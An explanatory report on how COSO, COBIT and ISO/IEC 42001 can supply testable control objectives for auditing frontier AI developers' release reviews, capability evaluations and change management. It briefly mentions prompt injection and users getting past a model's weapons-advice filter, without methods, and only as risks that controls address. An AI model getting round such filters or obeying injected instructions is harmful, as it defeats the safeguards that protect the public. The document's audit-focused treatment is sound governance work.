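# COSO, COBIT and ISO/IEC 42001 as sources of control objectives for AI safety

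## What is a control objective, and how is a control tested?

COSO's internal control framework, COBIT and ISO/IEC 42001 are published guides to how an organisation should control its own activities. COSO is a committee of American accounting and auditing associations, and most listed US companies use its framework to judge their controls over financial reporting. COBIT comes from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, and covers information technology. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI, and its Annex A lists controls. Auditors test companies against statements drawn from all three.

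Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. They test their models for dangerous abilities, decide partly on the results whether to release them, and publish policies on how they will do both. Checking whether developers follow these policies is new work for auditors, but auditors have long answered the same question about accounts and computer systems, starting from a control objective.

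### Objective, control and catalogue

Take the risk that a company releases a model before anyone has read its safety tests. A control is a rule, step or mechanism that keeps such a risk within limits or changes it. A control objective states the result that one or more controls must achieve, so that an auditor can test the controls against it. The standard for audits of financial controls at listed US companies, the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, has a compact definition: "a specific target against which to evaluate the effectiveness of controls". (The PCAOB, or Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, oversees the auditors of those companies.)

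An objective for the example might read: "No model reaches users until someone with the authority to stop the release has read the final safety test results and recorded a decision on them." One control that meets this objective is a lock in the release software. The lock opens only after a named safety reviewer, who does not report to the product team, has received the final test report, written down what it shows and approved the release.

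Other controls could meet the same objective. A company with forty employees might have no such software and rely on a meeting where the reviewer goes through the results before the chief executive decides. The PCAOB accepts that a smaller company may meet its objectives by different means, and the auditor judges whether those means are effective. The auditor does not have to test two controls that do the same job unless redundancy is itself an objective. It may well be one at a frontier developer, because a single missed review could lead to the public release of a dangerous model.

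Instead of writing control objectives from scratch, an organisation can draw on a control catalogue, which is a published set of control objectives, principles or practices. The guides from COSO, ISACA and ISO/IEC are all catalogues in this sense, though some of their entries are much closer than others to a statement that an auditor could test.

### Design and operation

Design effectiveness is whether a control would achieve its objective if people carried it out as written. Suppose the reviewer's form covers only whether the test team has run the tests. The reviewer can fill it in truthfully and on time at every release, and models will still go out with the results unread. Or suppose the lock accepts a report on an early version of the model while the company ships a later one. Following the control more diligently would not fix the problem in either case.

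A control operates effectively over a period if someone competent and authorised carried it out as designed. Suppose the form is well designed, but in August the reviewer was on leave and a junior colleague, who could not have stopped the launch, signed it instead. Under the PCAOB's definitions, this is a deficiency in operation even if the colleague read every page, because the colleague lacked the authority to perform the control.

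For design, a walkthrough is ordinarily enough. In a financial audit the auditor follows one transaction from its origin to the company's books and questions the staff at each step; in the example, the auditor would follow one model from its last round of training to its launch. Operation takes more. The PCAOB lists four kinds of test, in order of the evidence that they ordinarily produce, from least to most:

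- Inquiry. The auditor asks the reviewer how she handles a test report. Inquiry alone is never sufficient evidence that a control is effective.
- Observation. The auditor sits in on a review. This covers one occasion, and people who know that an auditor is watching may take more care than usual.
- Inspection. The auditor collects the forms, the test reports and the release logs, and compares their dates and contents.
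- Reperformance. The auditor takes an old test report, does the review again and compares the conclusion with the one on file.

Inspection can mislead when the control is a review, because a signature is the easiest thing to inspect. The Center for Audit Quality (2019), which represents the auditors of US public companies, warns that a sign-off alone provides little or no evidence that a review works. Its guidance points auditors to the steps the reviewer took to find and investigate significant departures from what she expected, and to the conclusions she reached. In the example, a message in which the reviewer sent a strange result back to the test team, together with the explanation she accepted, would be better evidence than a signature dated before the launch.

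Reperformance is also harder here than in a finance department. An auditor can recalculate an invoice, but needs a specialist to judge whether a reviewer drew the right conclusion from a test of biological knowledge. The PCAOB lists a control's complexity and the significance of the judgements it involves among the factors that make it riskier, and asks for more evidence as the risk rises.

### What a clean sample proves

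Where a control operates often, auditors test a sample. Suppose the company reviews every change to a model already in use, thousands of them a year, and the auditor picks 25 at random and finds all 25 in order. If the control really fails in a proportion p of cases, the chance of drawing 25 good ones is (1 − p)^25. The largest failure rate that still leaves a 5% chance of such a clean sample solves

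(1 − p)^25 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/25) ≈ 0.113.

If an auditor tests 25 instances of a control and finds no failures, the upper limit on the control's failure rate is about 11% at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 instances without a failure, and lowering it to 1% takes 299. A single failure among the 25 raises the limit to almost 18%.

Whether 11% is tolerable depends on the consequences of a failure. The PCAOB allows a control to have some deviations and still count as effective. That is sensible for expense claims, but much harder to accept where one unread report could lead to the release of a model that helps people carry out an attack.

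Full releases raise a further difficulty because there are so few of them. In late 2025, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cited a rate of about one major model release every 110 days, or about three a year. An auditor can examine all three and know exactly what happened, but three clean cases are weak evidence about the next release. The same formula gives an upper limit of 63%, and even that assumes the process stays the same from one release to the next. For a control that operates so rarely, the auditor has to rely on its design and on close reperformance of each case.

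The PCAOB requires auditors to test a control directly. They may not infer that it works because they found no errors in the accounts. By the same reasoning, a year without a disaster does not show that anyone read the safety test results.

### Who does the testing

Many large companies divide the work on risk among three groups, an arrangement the Institute of Internal Auditors promotes as the three lines model. The teams that build and run the product deal with risk in their daily work. Risk managers and compliance staff set rules for those teams and check on them. Internal audit evaluates the risk managers' work and reports to the board of directors instead of to the executives.

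Schuett (2023) argued in *AGI labs need an internal audit function* that frontier developers should have such a team. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks.) The paper's main argument is that many directors work part-time and rely on what executives report to them, and a head of research whose career would gain from a launch has a reason to play down its risks. A chief risk officer tells the board how large the risk is, and a chief audit executive, whom the other executives cannot overrule, tells it how far to trust that report. Schuett adds that auditors could find flaws in a company's methods before they hurt anyone, that a visible audit team would signal responsibility, and that the team could be a safe contact for an engineer who fears dismissal for speaking up. One suggested audit method is to ask an engineer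 to break a policy and see whether anyone notices.

In a survey that Schuett cites, 86% of 51 experts agreed that these companies should have an internal audit team. Based on public information, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to have one in 2023. The evidence that a team would help is weaker than this agreement suggests. Studies in other industries associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but Schuett concedes that these are not the benefits claimed for AI companies and that the findings may not carry over. An audit team also costs money, slows decisions, and depends on the quality of its members. The remaining argument, from incentives, is fairly strong because it applies wherever the people who gain from taking a risk also describe that risk to the board.

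Gomez and colleagues sort what auditors could examine into three levels. At the model level, auditors check whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect what the model can really do, and whether filters reliably block harmful output. This comes closest to examining the source of the danger, but it requires specialists who are scarce, and the findings become outdated as people discover new ways around a model's restrictions. At the system level, auditors examine access controls, logging, monitoring and incident response, and can use established IT auditing methods, including COBIT. They can learn whether the company would notice an attempt to bypass its safeguards, but not how often such attempts succeed.

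Governance-level audits cover board oversight, release decisions, and the channels for reporting bad news upwards. They are the cheapest of these audits, and their findings stay valid the longest because companies seldom change who has the authority to make which decisions. However, they can miss technical problems. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, the credit reporting company, which had risk registers and incident policies in 2017 but left known software flaws unpatched, and attackers exploited them. They rate a combination of all three levels as the most robust option and the most expensive. These ratings are their own judgement and are not based on records of actual audits at frontier developers.

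Their proposed tests are concrete enough to use. One is to compare the cryptographic fingerprints of the model the company evaluated and the model it shipped, which would show whether the lock had accepted a report on the wrong version. Another is to search board and committee minutes for launches that went ahead despite a recorded, unresolved safety concern. Both tests depend on access, and Gomez and colleagues point out that without interviews and incident records, auditors can judge only a control's design, not whether it works in practice.

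### Three processes and the rules around them

In a pre-deployment safety review, a company decides whether it may release or use a model, and on what conditions. The review can also cover internal deployment, which is the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before public release.

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help with a serious cyberattack. Governing these evaluations means deciding who designs and runs them, how much effort goes into elicitation (bringing out the most the model can do), and which result counts as crossing a capability threshold, the level at which the company must strengthen its safeguards or halt.

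Escalation means passing a finding, concern or incident to someone with authority to act on it, within a set time.

A safety framework, the published policy in which a frontier developer says which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them, ties these together. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, final since July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Among other things, signatories must assign responsibility for assurance over their risk management and report the results to the board or an equivalent body. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework and comply with it, and sets a 15-day limit for reporting critical safety incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). New York's RAISE Act closely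 follows SB 53 but shortens the limit to 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that registration had opened. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft federal bill that would override these state laws.

### Why the criteria should not be the company's alone

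The RAISE Act, as posted on the New York State Senate's website, allows the attorney general to seek up to $1 million from a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework, and up to $3 million for each later violation. The act lists the topics a framework must cover, including thresholds, safeguards and the review before deployment, but the developer writes the content. The developer may also change that content, as long as it publishes any material change with a justification within thirty days.

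An auditor who has only a company's safety framework to work from can establish whether the company kept its commitments, but can establish little about whether those commitments reduce risk. For example, a framework might contain the sentence "we consult the safety team before release". An email to the safety team on the morning of the launch would satisfy it, so the auditor would have to report full compliance, even though the risk that nobody reads the test results would be as large as before.

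In financial auditing, the criteria come from a body outside the company. The PCAOB tells auditors to use the same "suitable, recognized control framework" that the company's managers use for their own yearly assessment, and the model audit report in its standard names COSO's framework as an example. Managers still choose their controls, but any reader of the audit report can look up the criteria. Gomez and colleagues note that outsiders may dismiss a purely in-house audit as "marking one's own homework". That objection is stronger if the company also writes all the criteria.

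Developers know far more about dangerous capabilities than a standards committee, and a standard general enough for banks and hospitals may have nothing useful to offer on testing whether a model helps with bioweapons. This is a reason to divide the work. A catalogue can supply the objective that someone independent of the launch reads the evidence before the decision, while the developer supplies the tests, thresholds and deadlines. The RAISE Act allows this division, since it requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice.

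## What does COSO ask for, and how is it tested?

Five associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives founded COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, in 1985, after a series of fraudulent company accounts had embarrassed their professions. The associations sponsored a commission on fraudulent reporting, chaired by James Treadway, a former member of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. In 1987 Treadway's commission called for a workable framework for internal control. Two former COSO chairs recall in the preface to COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Sustainability Reporting (ICSR)* (2023) that the term had no good formal definition at the time. COSO defined it in its first framework in 1992. A proposal to make companies evaluate and report on their internal control failed, so they remained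 free to ignore the framework.

That changed after a second wave of accounting scandals around 2000. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers of listed US companies to assess their controls over financial reporting every year, and larger companies also need an external auditor's report. The SEC let companies use any suitable framework, meaning one that is free from bias, allows reasonably consistent measurement, omits nothing that would change the conclusion, and is relevant to financial reporting. In its final rule, quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *COSO's Internal Control Integrated Framework*, the SEC confirmed that COSO's framework met these criteria, and most companies used it.

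### Five components and seventeen principles

The current edition of COSO's *Internal Control — Integrated Framework* (2013) defines internal control as a process that a company's board, managers and staff carry out, so manuals alone do not count. The purpose of the process is to give "reasonable assurance" that the company will achieve its objectives.

COSO sorts objectives into three kinds. Operations objectives concern how effectively and efficiently the company works, including how it protects its assets. Reporting objectives concern the reliability, timeliness and transparency of internal and external reports, both financial and non-financial. Compliance objectives concern following laws and regulations.

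COSO classifies following a company's own policies as an operations objective and reserves the compliance category for following the law. Keeping a voluntary promise to test models before release was therefore an operations objective for a frontier developer. It became a compliance objective as well for large developers when California's SB 53 required them to follow their published frameworks.

Whatever the objective, COSO looks for the same five components, which it divides into 17 principles:

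| Component | Principles, in short | Points of focus |
|---|---|---|
| Control environment | 1. Show commitment to integrity and ethical values. 2. Have a board that is independent of management and oversees internal control. 3. Set up structures, reporting lines and authority. 4. Attract, develop and keep competent people. 5. Hold individuals to account for their control duties. | 20 |
| Risk assessment | 6. State objectives clearly enough to reveal the risks to them. 7. Identify and analyse those risks. 8. Consider the potential for fraud. 9. Identify and assess significant changes. | 27 |
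| Control activities | 10. Choose controls that bring risks down to an acceptable level. 11. Choose general controls over technology. 12. Put controls into effect through policies and procedures. | 16 |
| Information and communication | 13. Use relevant, good-quality information. 14. Communicate inside the organisation. 15. Communicate with outside parties. | 14 |
| Monitoring activities | 16. Evaluate whether the components are in place and working. 17. Report deficiencies promptly to those who must correct them. | 10 |

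The 87 points of focus describe important characteristics of the principles, and COSO tried to keep people from using them as a checklist. An early draft of the 2013 edition called them "attributes" and presumed that every company would have them in place. COSO dropped both the word and the presumption after some respondents objected that managers, auditors and regulators would check off the points mechanically. Managers may now decide that some points do not suit their company and add others, and COSO does not require them to assess the points one by one. An auditor who sees that a point of focus is missing therefore does not have a finding until they show that the company falls short of the principle.

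COSO presumes that all 17 principles are relevant and allows exceptions only in rare situations. A company must pass two tests to call its internal control effective.

The first requirement is that each component and each relevant principle is "present and functioning". A principle is present if the company has included it in the system's design and put it into place, and functioning if it continues to exist in the company's daily work. This distinction resembles the one between design and operating effectiveness, but it applies to a whole principle, which may depend on a dozen controls. Under principle 4, on competence, a developer might require a trained biologist to review every test of biological knowledge, and appoint one. If she leaves in March and untrained colleagues fill in until December, the principle is present but has not functioned for most of the year.

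The second test is whether the five components operate together to reduce the risk of missing an objective to an acceptable level. Suppose the risk team updates its list of dangerous capabilities every quarter, but the release team's checklist still uses last year's list. Even if both teams do their work on schedule, a model could be released without a test for the newest dangerous capability.

A single major deficiency is enough for a company's internal control system to fail under COSO. One missing principle can't be offset by the other sixteen, which makes COSO stricter than its general wording suggests. COSO is much less specific about evidence. Companies may use ongoing evaluations built into daily work, separate periodic ones, or both. The frequency of the separate evaluations depends partly on the risk and on how well the ongoing ones work. COSO also publishes templates for the assessment,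 but in a US financial audit, the PCAOB's standard sets how the auditor must test a control and how much evidence to collect.

### Management sets the objectives first

COSO's 17 principles are all less specific than a rule such as "No model reaches users until someone with the authority to stop the release has read the final safety test results." The company has to write such rules itself, and COSO describes how in four steps. First, outside parties establish laws and standards. Second, management sets the company's objectives, taking those laws and standards into account. Third, management specifies the objectives in terms that someone can measure or observe. Fourth, it uses them to look for risks. Only the third and fourth steps are part of internal control.

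The sale of equipment is one of COSO's examples. An outside body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, sets the rule for when a company may count a sale as revenue. The company makes following that rule its objective and can then derive sub-objectives: staff record every sale on time, at the correct amount and in the right account. These sub-objectives are control objectives, and they are specific enough for an auditor to test as written.

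In a second example, a company wants to sell and replace its stock twelve times a year. COSO enters "not applicable" under the heading of what outside parties establish, because nobody outside the company sets this target. COSO accepts that competent people will choose different targets.

COSO states that "internal control cannot dictate or establish what an entity's objectives should be." It also excludes from internal control a company's decisions about how much overall risk to accept, how much tolerance to allow for missing a particular objective, and how to respond to a risk. At a frontier developer, these decisions matter most. A capability threshold expresses a tolerance for risk, and choosing stronger safeguards over a halt is a risk response. A company could set its thresholds so high that no model would ever reach them, run an orderly process around them, and still satisfy all 17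 principles.

COSO offers some protection against this. Under principle 6, managers have to check whether an objective is suitable and pass any doubts back to the people who set it. COSO suggests that they compare it with the company's strategy, its risk tolerance and the law, and ask whether it is specific and measurable. These checks would catch a vague promise such as "we consult the safety team", but probably not a lax threshold, which can be specific, fit the company's strategy and break no law. In financial reporting, accounting rules from outside the company address this problem. For dangerous capabilities, lawmakers or a standards body would have to supply comparable rules.

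### The limits that COSO states

Reasonable assurance is less than absolute assurance, and COSO lists the reasons even an effective system can fail. The objectives may be unsuitable. People make simple errors, and their judgement can be faulty or biased. People can also collude to get around a control, for example if a safety reviewer and a product manager agree to backdate a form.

Managers can also override controls. If a software lock prevents a model's release until the reviewer approves, a chief executive can tell an engineer to bypass the lock. An independent board makes this riskier for the executive, but COSO still counts override as a limit of every control system. An audit opinion on a developer's controls would have the same weakness, which would matter most under heavy pressure to launch.

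The last limit is events outside the company's control. An effective system gives reasonable assurance that the company meets its reporting and compliance objectives. It gives the same assurance for operations objectives only if outside events are unlikely to have much effect, or if the company can predict them and soften their impact. Otherwise, the system gives the board only an understanding of how well the company is managing its operations.

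Much of the harm a released model could do depends on outsiders, who may find a way around its safeguards months later. By COSO's reasoning, a developer can have reasonable assurance that it followed the law and reported its test results correctly, but seldom that nobody will use its model in an attack. Readers of an audit report on a developer's safety controls should check which of these objectives the opinion covers.

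### A precedent outside finance

The 2013 edition of COSO's framework removed the word "financial" from its reporting objective, which opened the framework to reports of every kind. COSO's 2023 guide to sustainability reporting is the fullest example of this wider use. Companies were publishing figures such as greenhouse gas emissions and the make-up of their workforce, and they often kept the underlying data in spreadsheets with few formal controls.

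*COSO Issues Supplemental Guidance on Internal Control Over Sustainability Reporting* (2023), by the consulting firm Protiviti, reports that over 96% of S&P 500 companies already published sustainability reports voluntarily. No rule required them to evaluate the controls behind the figures, as Sarbanes-Oxley does for financial accounts. COSO's guide keeps all 17 principles and rewords the points of focus. It also recommends the framework for essentially any activity, such as payroll, safety and sourcing. Protiviti predicted that the guide would become a de facto standard, even though COSO labels it nonauthoritative. One of the guide's six authors was a senior managing director at Protiviti, so the firm had an interest in the guide's success.

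Frontier developers are in a similar position, since many began to publish safety test results before any law required it. The framework could help them in the same way, by making it more likely that published results match what the testers recorded. But companies reporting emissions typically follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, an external standard that defines what to count and expresses it in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Safety testing has no agreed unit for how much a model would help someone plan a cyberattack. Even for emissions, controls over reporting can show only that a figure is right, and somebody else has to decide whether it is low enough.

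In 2023, COSO found few established best practices and few companies that seemed to have an effective, integrated system of control over this information. The precedent is good evidence that the principles can be reworded for a new subject, but not that the reports became more accurate.

### The 2026 guidance on generative AI

COSO took up generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code, in February 2026. Emett, Eulerich and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)*, sort the uses of these systems into eight types by what the AI does, because product names change too quickly. For each type they list typical risks, controls under all five components, metrics, and artifacts, by which they mean tangible evidence that a control exists and works. A small selection gives the flavour:

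| Capability type | A risk | A metric | An artifact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data extraction and ingestion | The AI misreads a poor scan | Accuracy per field and template | Policy on confidence thresholds |
| Data transformation and integration | A mapping error silently corrupts records | Share of rules with automated tests | Change tickets and approvals |
| Automated transaction processing and reconciliation | The AI misclassifies transactions | Rates of reversals and overrides | Threshold register |
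| Workflow orchestration and autonomous tasks | Work goes to someone who should not handle it | Conflicts between duties | Results of simulations |
| Judgement, forecasting and insight | The AI invents content | Forecast error | Decision memos |
| Monitoring and continuous review | Too many alerts hide a real incident | Share of real incidents detected | Tuning logs |
| Knowledge retrieval and summarisation | Sources are out of date | Share of summaries that need correction | Source inventory |
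| Human–AI collaboration | Staff enter sensitive data | Data leaks | Prompt filtering policy |

KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026) notes that the roadmap is neither an update of the 2013 framework nor a complete list of risks or controls. An auditor can borrow from it, but cannot conclude that a company's controls are adequate just because it has all the ones listed.

For checking what an AI system produces, Emett and colleagues describe five approaches, and the right combination depends on the risk and the purpose of the control:

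- People review the output, which can mean redoing all of it or sampling only the exceptions.
- Testers run the system on a prepared set of cases, including unusual ones.
- Staff compare its output with that of other models or of a fixed algorithm.
- Software monitors the output for anomalies and for drift, a gradual loss of accuracy.
- An independent third party reviews or certifies the system.

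How much evidence a company needs depends partly on "AI reliance", which exists when managers depend on an AI system's output as part of their evidence that a control over financial reporting is well designed or works. For example, if an AI matches accounting entries to documents and a manager approves the postings after looking only at the AI's output, the company is relying on the AI. It then has to document the prompt, configuration and model version, explain how it chose its samples and resolved exceptions, and keep enough evidence for an auditor. If an employee redoes the matching, for all items or for a sample, and records the review, there is no reliance and less evidence may be enough.

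### One example from risk to test

Emett and colleagues describe an AI agent that reconciles accounts, for instance by matching payments to invoices. The risks they list include misclassified transactions and "threshold creep", in which the criteria for automatic posting gradually loosen until too many transactions are posted without review.

Under this control, the agent posts a match by itself only if its confidence exceeds a validated threshold and the item breaks no policy. Everything else goes to a queue for human review, with enough context for the reviewer to decide. Several people must approve any change to the threshold, the change is logged, and postings are sampled afterwards. Staff also monitor the model for changes in behaviour.

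The guidance gives no figures for this example, so suppose the threshold is 0.95, the agent posts 40,000 matches a month, and the finance director accepts an error rate of up to 1%. An auditor could then write this control objective: "The agent posts without human review only where no more than 1% of its matches are wrong."

To test the design, the auditor checks whether a threshold of 0.95 keeps errors below 1%. The system produces the score, which is not a measured accuracy, so the auditor draws 299 matches at random from those above the threshold and has a person redo each one. If all are right, the error rate is below about 1% at 95% confidence. That could still mean up to 400 wrong postings a month, and the errors may cluster in unusual items such as invoices in foreign currencies. Those items need their own sample, and large amounts may need human review whatever the score.

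To test whether the control operated, the auditor takes the year's threshold changes from the system's own log, since a list from the finance team might leave some out. Each change should have approvals dated before it took effect, and the auditor examines a sample of postings made afterwards. In a test copy, the auditor can try to lower the threshold from a single account and see whether the system blocks the change. The auditor also considers the model version, because if the vendor replaced the model in June, a sample from March is evidence about a model the company no longer uses. Finally, the auditor checks what the reviewers did with some of the items in the queue.

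Metrics help direct this work but cannot replace it. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* recommends watching transaction volume, transaction size and the percentage of overrides for signs of drift. But overrides may become rarer because the matches have improved or because reviewers have stopped checking them. KPMG says that confidence scores and accuracy dashboards also need validation.

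### Several tolerances instead of pass or fail

Emett and colleagues suggest that the definition of a control failure may have to change because generative AI gives variable results. A company would set acceptable ranges for several qualities instead of using a single pass or fail. They mention accuracy, data leakage, bias, explainability, cybersecurity and how fast the model changes, but don't propose figures for any of them.

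This works well for the AI's output but badly for the human decisions around it. An agent that gets 0.8% of its matches wrong is within a 1% limit, so each wrong posting need not count as a failed control. But if one employee, acting alone, lowered the threshold, the approval control failed even if every posting that month was correct.

The guidance also leaves open what happens when a system does well on five ranges and slightly misses the sixth. A frontier developer that used several ranges in this way for its release decisions would have to decide beforehand whether one miss is enough to stop a launch, because a team that wants to ship could easily argue that good scores elsewhere make up for it.

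### Written for companies that use AI

The intended readers are managers who use AI systems, finance and compliance staff, IT governance teams, board committees and auditors. They worry about hallucination (an AI stating falsehoods with confidence), drift, prompt injection (instructions hidden in the input that hijack the system), and vendors who change a model with little notice. In one case study, a vendor's update made a contract-reading tool less accurate, and the company restored the old version within 24 hours.

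A frontier developer is the vendor in that relationship, and it cannot take back a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, once it has published them. Some of the guidance still applies to it. Recording the exact model version and configuration is as useful for a safety test as for an invoice, and so is having different people make and approve changes to settings. A developer that uses AI to grade its safety tests could also apply the rules on reliance, though they were written for financial reporting.

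But the guidance has no entry for testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon, or for deciding whether to release the model. Emett and colleagues' examples of "safety and reliability failures" are hallucinations in regulated disclosures, biased outcomes, privacy leaks and weakness against prompt injection. One of the five authors works at Meta, which trains large models, but his job there is in finance.

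They also leave out ordinary IT controls, such as network security, changes to non-AI software, and separation of duties in accounting systems. They write that these controls remain necessary but that established guidance already covers them.

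## What does COBIT ask for, and how is it tested?

COBIT is probably the best-known guidance on ordinary IT controls. ISACA introduced it in 1996 as an organised set of controls for IT, according to Help Net Security's *ISACA refreshes COBIT framework to address latest business technology trends and standards*. The name stood for Control Objectives for Information and related Technology. COBIT has since grown into a general guide to running a company's technology, and much of its best advice on testing is in older or separate publications.

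### From 318 control objectives to COBIT 7

The third edition, from 2000, still matched the name. Its publisher, the IT Governance Institute, a research body linked to ISACA, defined a control objective much as the PCAOB does, as the result that control procedures should achieve. The edition had 34 high-level objectives, one for each IT process, and 318 detailed ones below them. "Manage changes", for example, was process AI6. (The letters stood for acquisition and implementation.)

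COBIT 2019, which ISACA published in late 2018, has 40 governance and management objectives, divided into 231 practices and then 1,202 activities. None of the three levels is called a "control objective" any more. An objective's title, such as "Managed IT Changes", describes a process in good order, so an auditor who wants a specific result to test has to use the practices and activities, and often has to reword them.

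ISACA released a newer edition, COBIT 7, in November 2026. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *COBIT 7 adds AI risk scenarios to ISACA's governance framework*, the main changes include a module for assessing performance, more detailed activities, and a simpler procedure for adapting COBIT to a company. That procedure uses "design factors", which are traits such as a company's size, strategy and legal duties that affect which objectives it should put first. The new AI risk scenarios belong to one of these factors, the company's risk profile. They could raise the priority of an objective such as vendor management, but neither they nor the other changes Pogorelec lists are objectives for AI.

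ISACA expanded the activities, so an auditor who cites one should say which edition it comes from. A developer that built its controls around COBIT 2019 may not yet have compared those controls with the new text.

### Five domains, and who answers for them

COBIT 2019 groups its 40 objectives into five domains:

| Domain | Objectives | What it covers | An example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate, Direct and Monitor (EDM) | 5 | The governing body weighs options, sets direction and checks results | EDM05 Ensured Stakeholder Engagement |
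| Align, Plan and Organize (APO) | 14 | Strategy, organisation and supporting work | APO10 Managed Vendors |
| Build, Acquire and Implement (BAI) | 11 | Defining, obtaining and introducing systems | BAI06 Managed IT Changes |
| Deliver, Service and Support (DSS) | 6 | Daily operation, support and security | DSS05 Managed Security Services |
| Monitor, Evaluate and Assess (MEA) | 4 | Checking against targets, internal control objectives and outside requirements | MEA04 Managed Assurance |

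The first domain covers governance and the other four cover management. ISACA's *COBIT 2019 Framework* (2018) defines governance as weighing what stakeholders need, setting direction and monitoring whether the company follows it. In most companies, the board is responsible for governance, and managers under the chief executive plan, build, run and monitor the work.

At a frontier developer, deciding how much risk of serious misuse to accept would be governance, and running the safety tests would be management. Because COBIT separates the two, an auditor can raise a finding against the board. If the minutes show that the directors never set a risk limit and the research team chose its own, the governance objective may be unmet even if the tests are excellent.

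Like COSO, COBIT leaves the content of such decisions to the company. It describes which decisions a company has to take, who takes them and how. ISACA says that it does not determine a company's IT strategy or how much IT should cost. An auditor can use COBIT to ask who set a capability threshold and on what information, but not to judge whether the threshold is too high.

COBIT connects each objective to the company's wider aims through 13 "enterprise goals" and 13 "alignment goals" for technology. The enterprise goals include competitive products, managed business risk, compliance with the law and lower process costs. None of them is about harm to people outside the company. A developer can treat such harm as a business risk, but then it counts only to the extent that it hurts the company, for instance through a lawsuit.

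### One objective from top to bottom

Suppose users discover a way past the filter that stops a model from giving advice on weapons, and an engineer changes the filter within the hour. This is an emergency change to a live system, and it falls under BAI06, Managed IT Changes.

The objective is for a company to control all changes to its systems, including emergency repairs, so that it can make them quickly and reliably without damaging those systems. The objective is too broad to test as written, because almost any company could claim to meet it.

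BAI06 has four practices. BAI06.01 covers evaluating, prioritising and authorising change requests, BAI06.02 covers emergency changes, BAI06.03 covers tracking and reporting the status of changes, and BAI06.04 covers closing and documenting them. The auditor would start with BAI06.02 for the Friday repair.

The activities under that practice are close to instructions. The company defines what counts as an emergency and writes a procedure for declaring an emergency change, assessing it, giving it preliminary approval, authorising it properly afterwards and recording it. It checks that any special access the engineer received ended when the work was done, and later reviews the change with the people concerned.

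Each practice also has a few example metrics. Those for emergency changes are the share of all changes that are emergency repairs and the number of emergency changes that nobody authorised afterwards. A sudden rise in that share could be an early sign that a team under pressure to launch is avoiding the normal approval process by calling everything an emergency.

The last level is the responsible role. COBIT distinguishes the people who are "responsible" for getting a task done from the one who is "accountable" for its success. As a principle, accountability can't be shared. A developer might make the engineer on duty responsible for the Friday repair and the head of safeguards accountable for it. COBIT 2019 lists 33 roles and bodies, including the board, the head of development and the privacy officer, but none whose job is to test AI models for dangerous abilities. ISACA expects companies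 to adapt the chart, so a frontier developer would add such a role itself.

An auditor could turn this into a control objective: "Someone with authority over the safeguards approves every emergency change to a filter before it takes effect, and the safety team reviews it within two working days." The approval and the later review come from COBIT. The developer has to set the two-day deadline, assign the review to the safety team, and decide that a filter counts as an IT system. An auditor should check that last decision at the start of any audit. If the company's register of changes covers servers and software but not filters, system prompts or newly trained versions of a model, BAI06 can appear fully met while the most dangerous changes bypass it.

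Besides processes and roles, COBIT describes five other components of each objective: information flows, skills, policies, culture, and the supporting services and infrastructure. Information flows are especially useful to an auditor because COBIT specifies where the results of each practice should go. Under DSS06.04, for example, staff who correct an error in a business process send evidence of the correction to MEA02.04, the practice for identifying and reporting weak controls. The auditor can pick a correction and check whether the evidence arrived.

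### Capability levels rate the process, not the model

ISACA gives every activity a capability level, and a process reaches a level once the company successfully performs all the activities at that level. The scale runs from 0 to 5. The right-hand column applies it to emergency changes at an imaginary developer:

| Level | How the process runs | Emergency changes to a filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It lacks any basic capability and may or may not meet its purpose | Engineers change filters as they see fit |
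| 1 | It more or less achieves its purpose with an incomplete set of activities | Engineers usually tell the safety team, but no rule requires it |
| 2 | It achieves its purpose with a basic but complete set of activities | Every change gets an approval and a later review |
| 3 | It is much more organised and typically well defined | All product teams follow one written procedure and use one register |
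| 4 | The company also measures its performance in numbers | Managers track how many reviews miss the two-day limit |
| 5 | The company also keeps improving it | Managers use those figures to change the procedure |

The word "capability" can be confusing at a frontier developer, because COBIT's capability levels measure how well people run a process, while capability evaluations test what a model can do. A company with a level 5 release process could still release a very dangerous model. A board report that mentions "capability level 4" should make clear whether it is rating a process or a model.

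A COBIT level also can't replace a test of operating effectiveness, because it describes which activities a company performs and how well it has organised them, not how often they fail. The auditor still has to draw a sample to find out how often engineers skip the later review.

### How auditors test against COBIT

COBIT's test guidance goes further than COSO's. The third edition came with a volume of *Audit Guidelines*, in which the IT Governance Institute set out the same four steps for each of the 34 high-level objectives. The auditor first learns what the business needs, what could go wrong and which controls exist, then judges whether those controls are suitable. Next, the auditor tests whether staff apply the controls consistently, and finally estimates the risk if the company misses the objective.

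The *IT Assurance Guide* of 2007, a companion to the fourth edition, develops this into three steps for carrying out an audit: test the design of the control, test its outcome, and document the impact of any weakness. It illustrates them with an audit of change management at a company that processes transactions.

To test the design, the auditor interviewed the people involved, collected the written procedures and drew a flowchart of the process. The change request form had a section on the likely impact, but the procedure did not make it mandatory, nobody rejected requests that left it blank, and there was no rule on who should check the assessment. The guide concludes, without needing a sample, that the design is flawed because changes could go live without a proper assessment of their risks.

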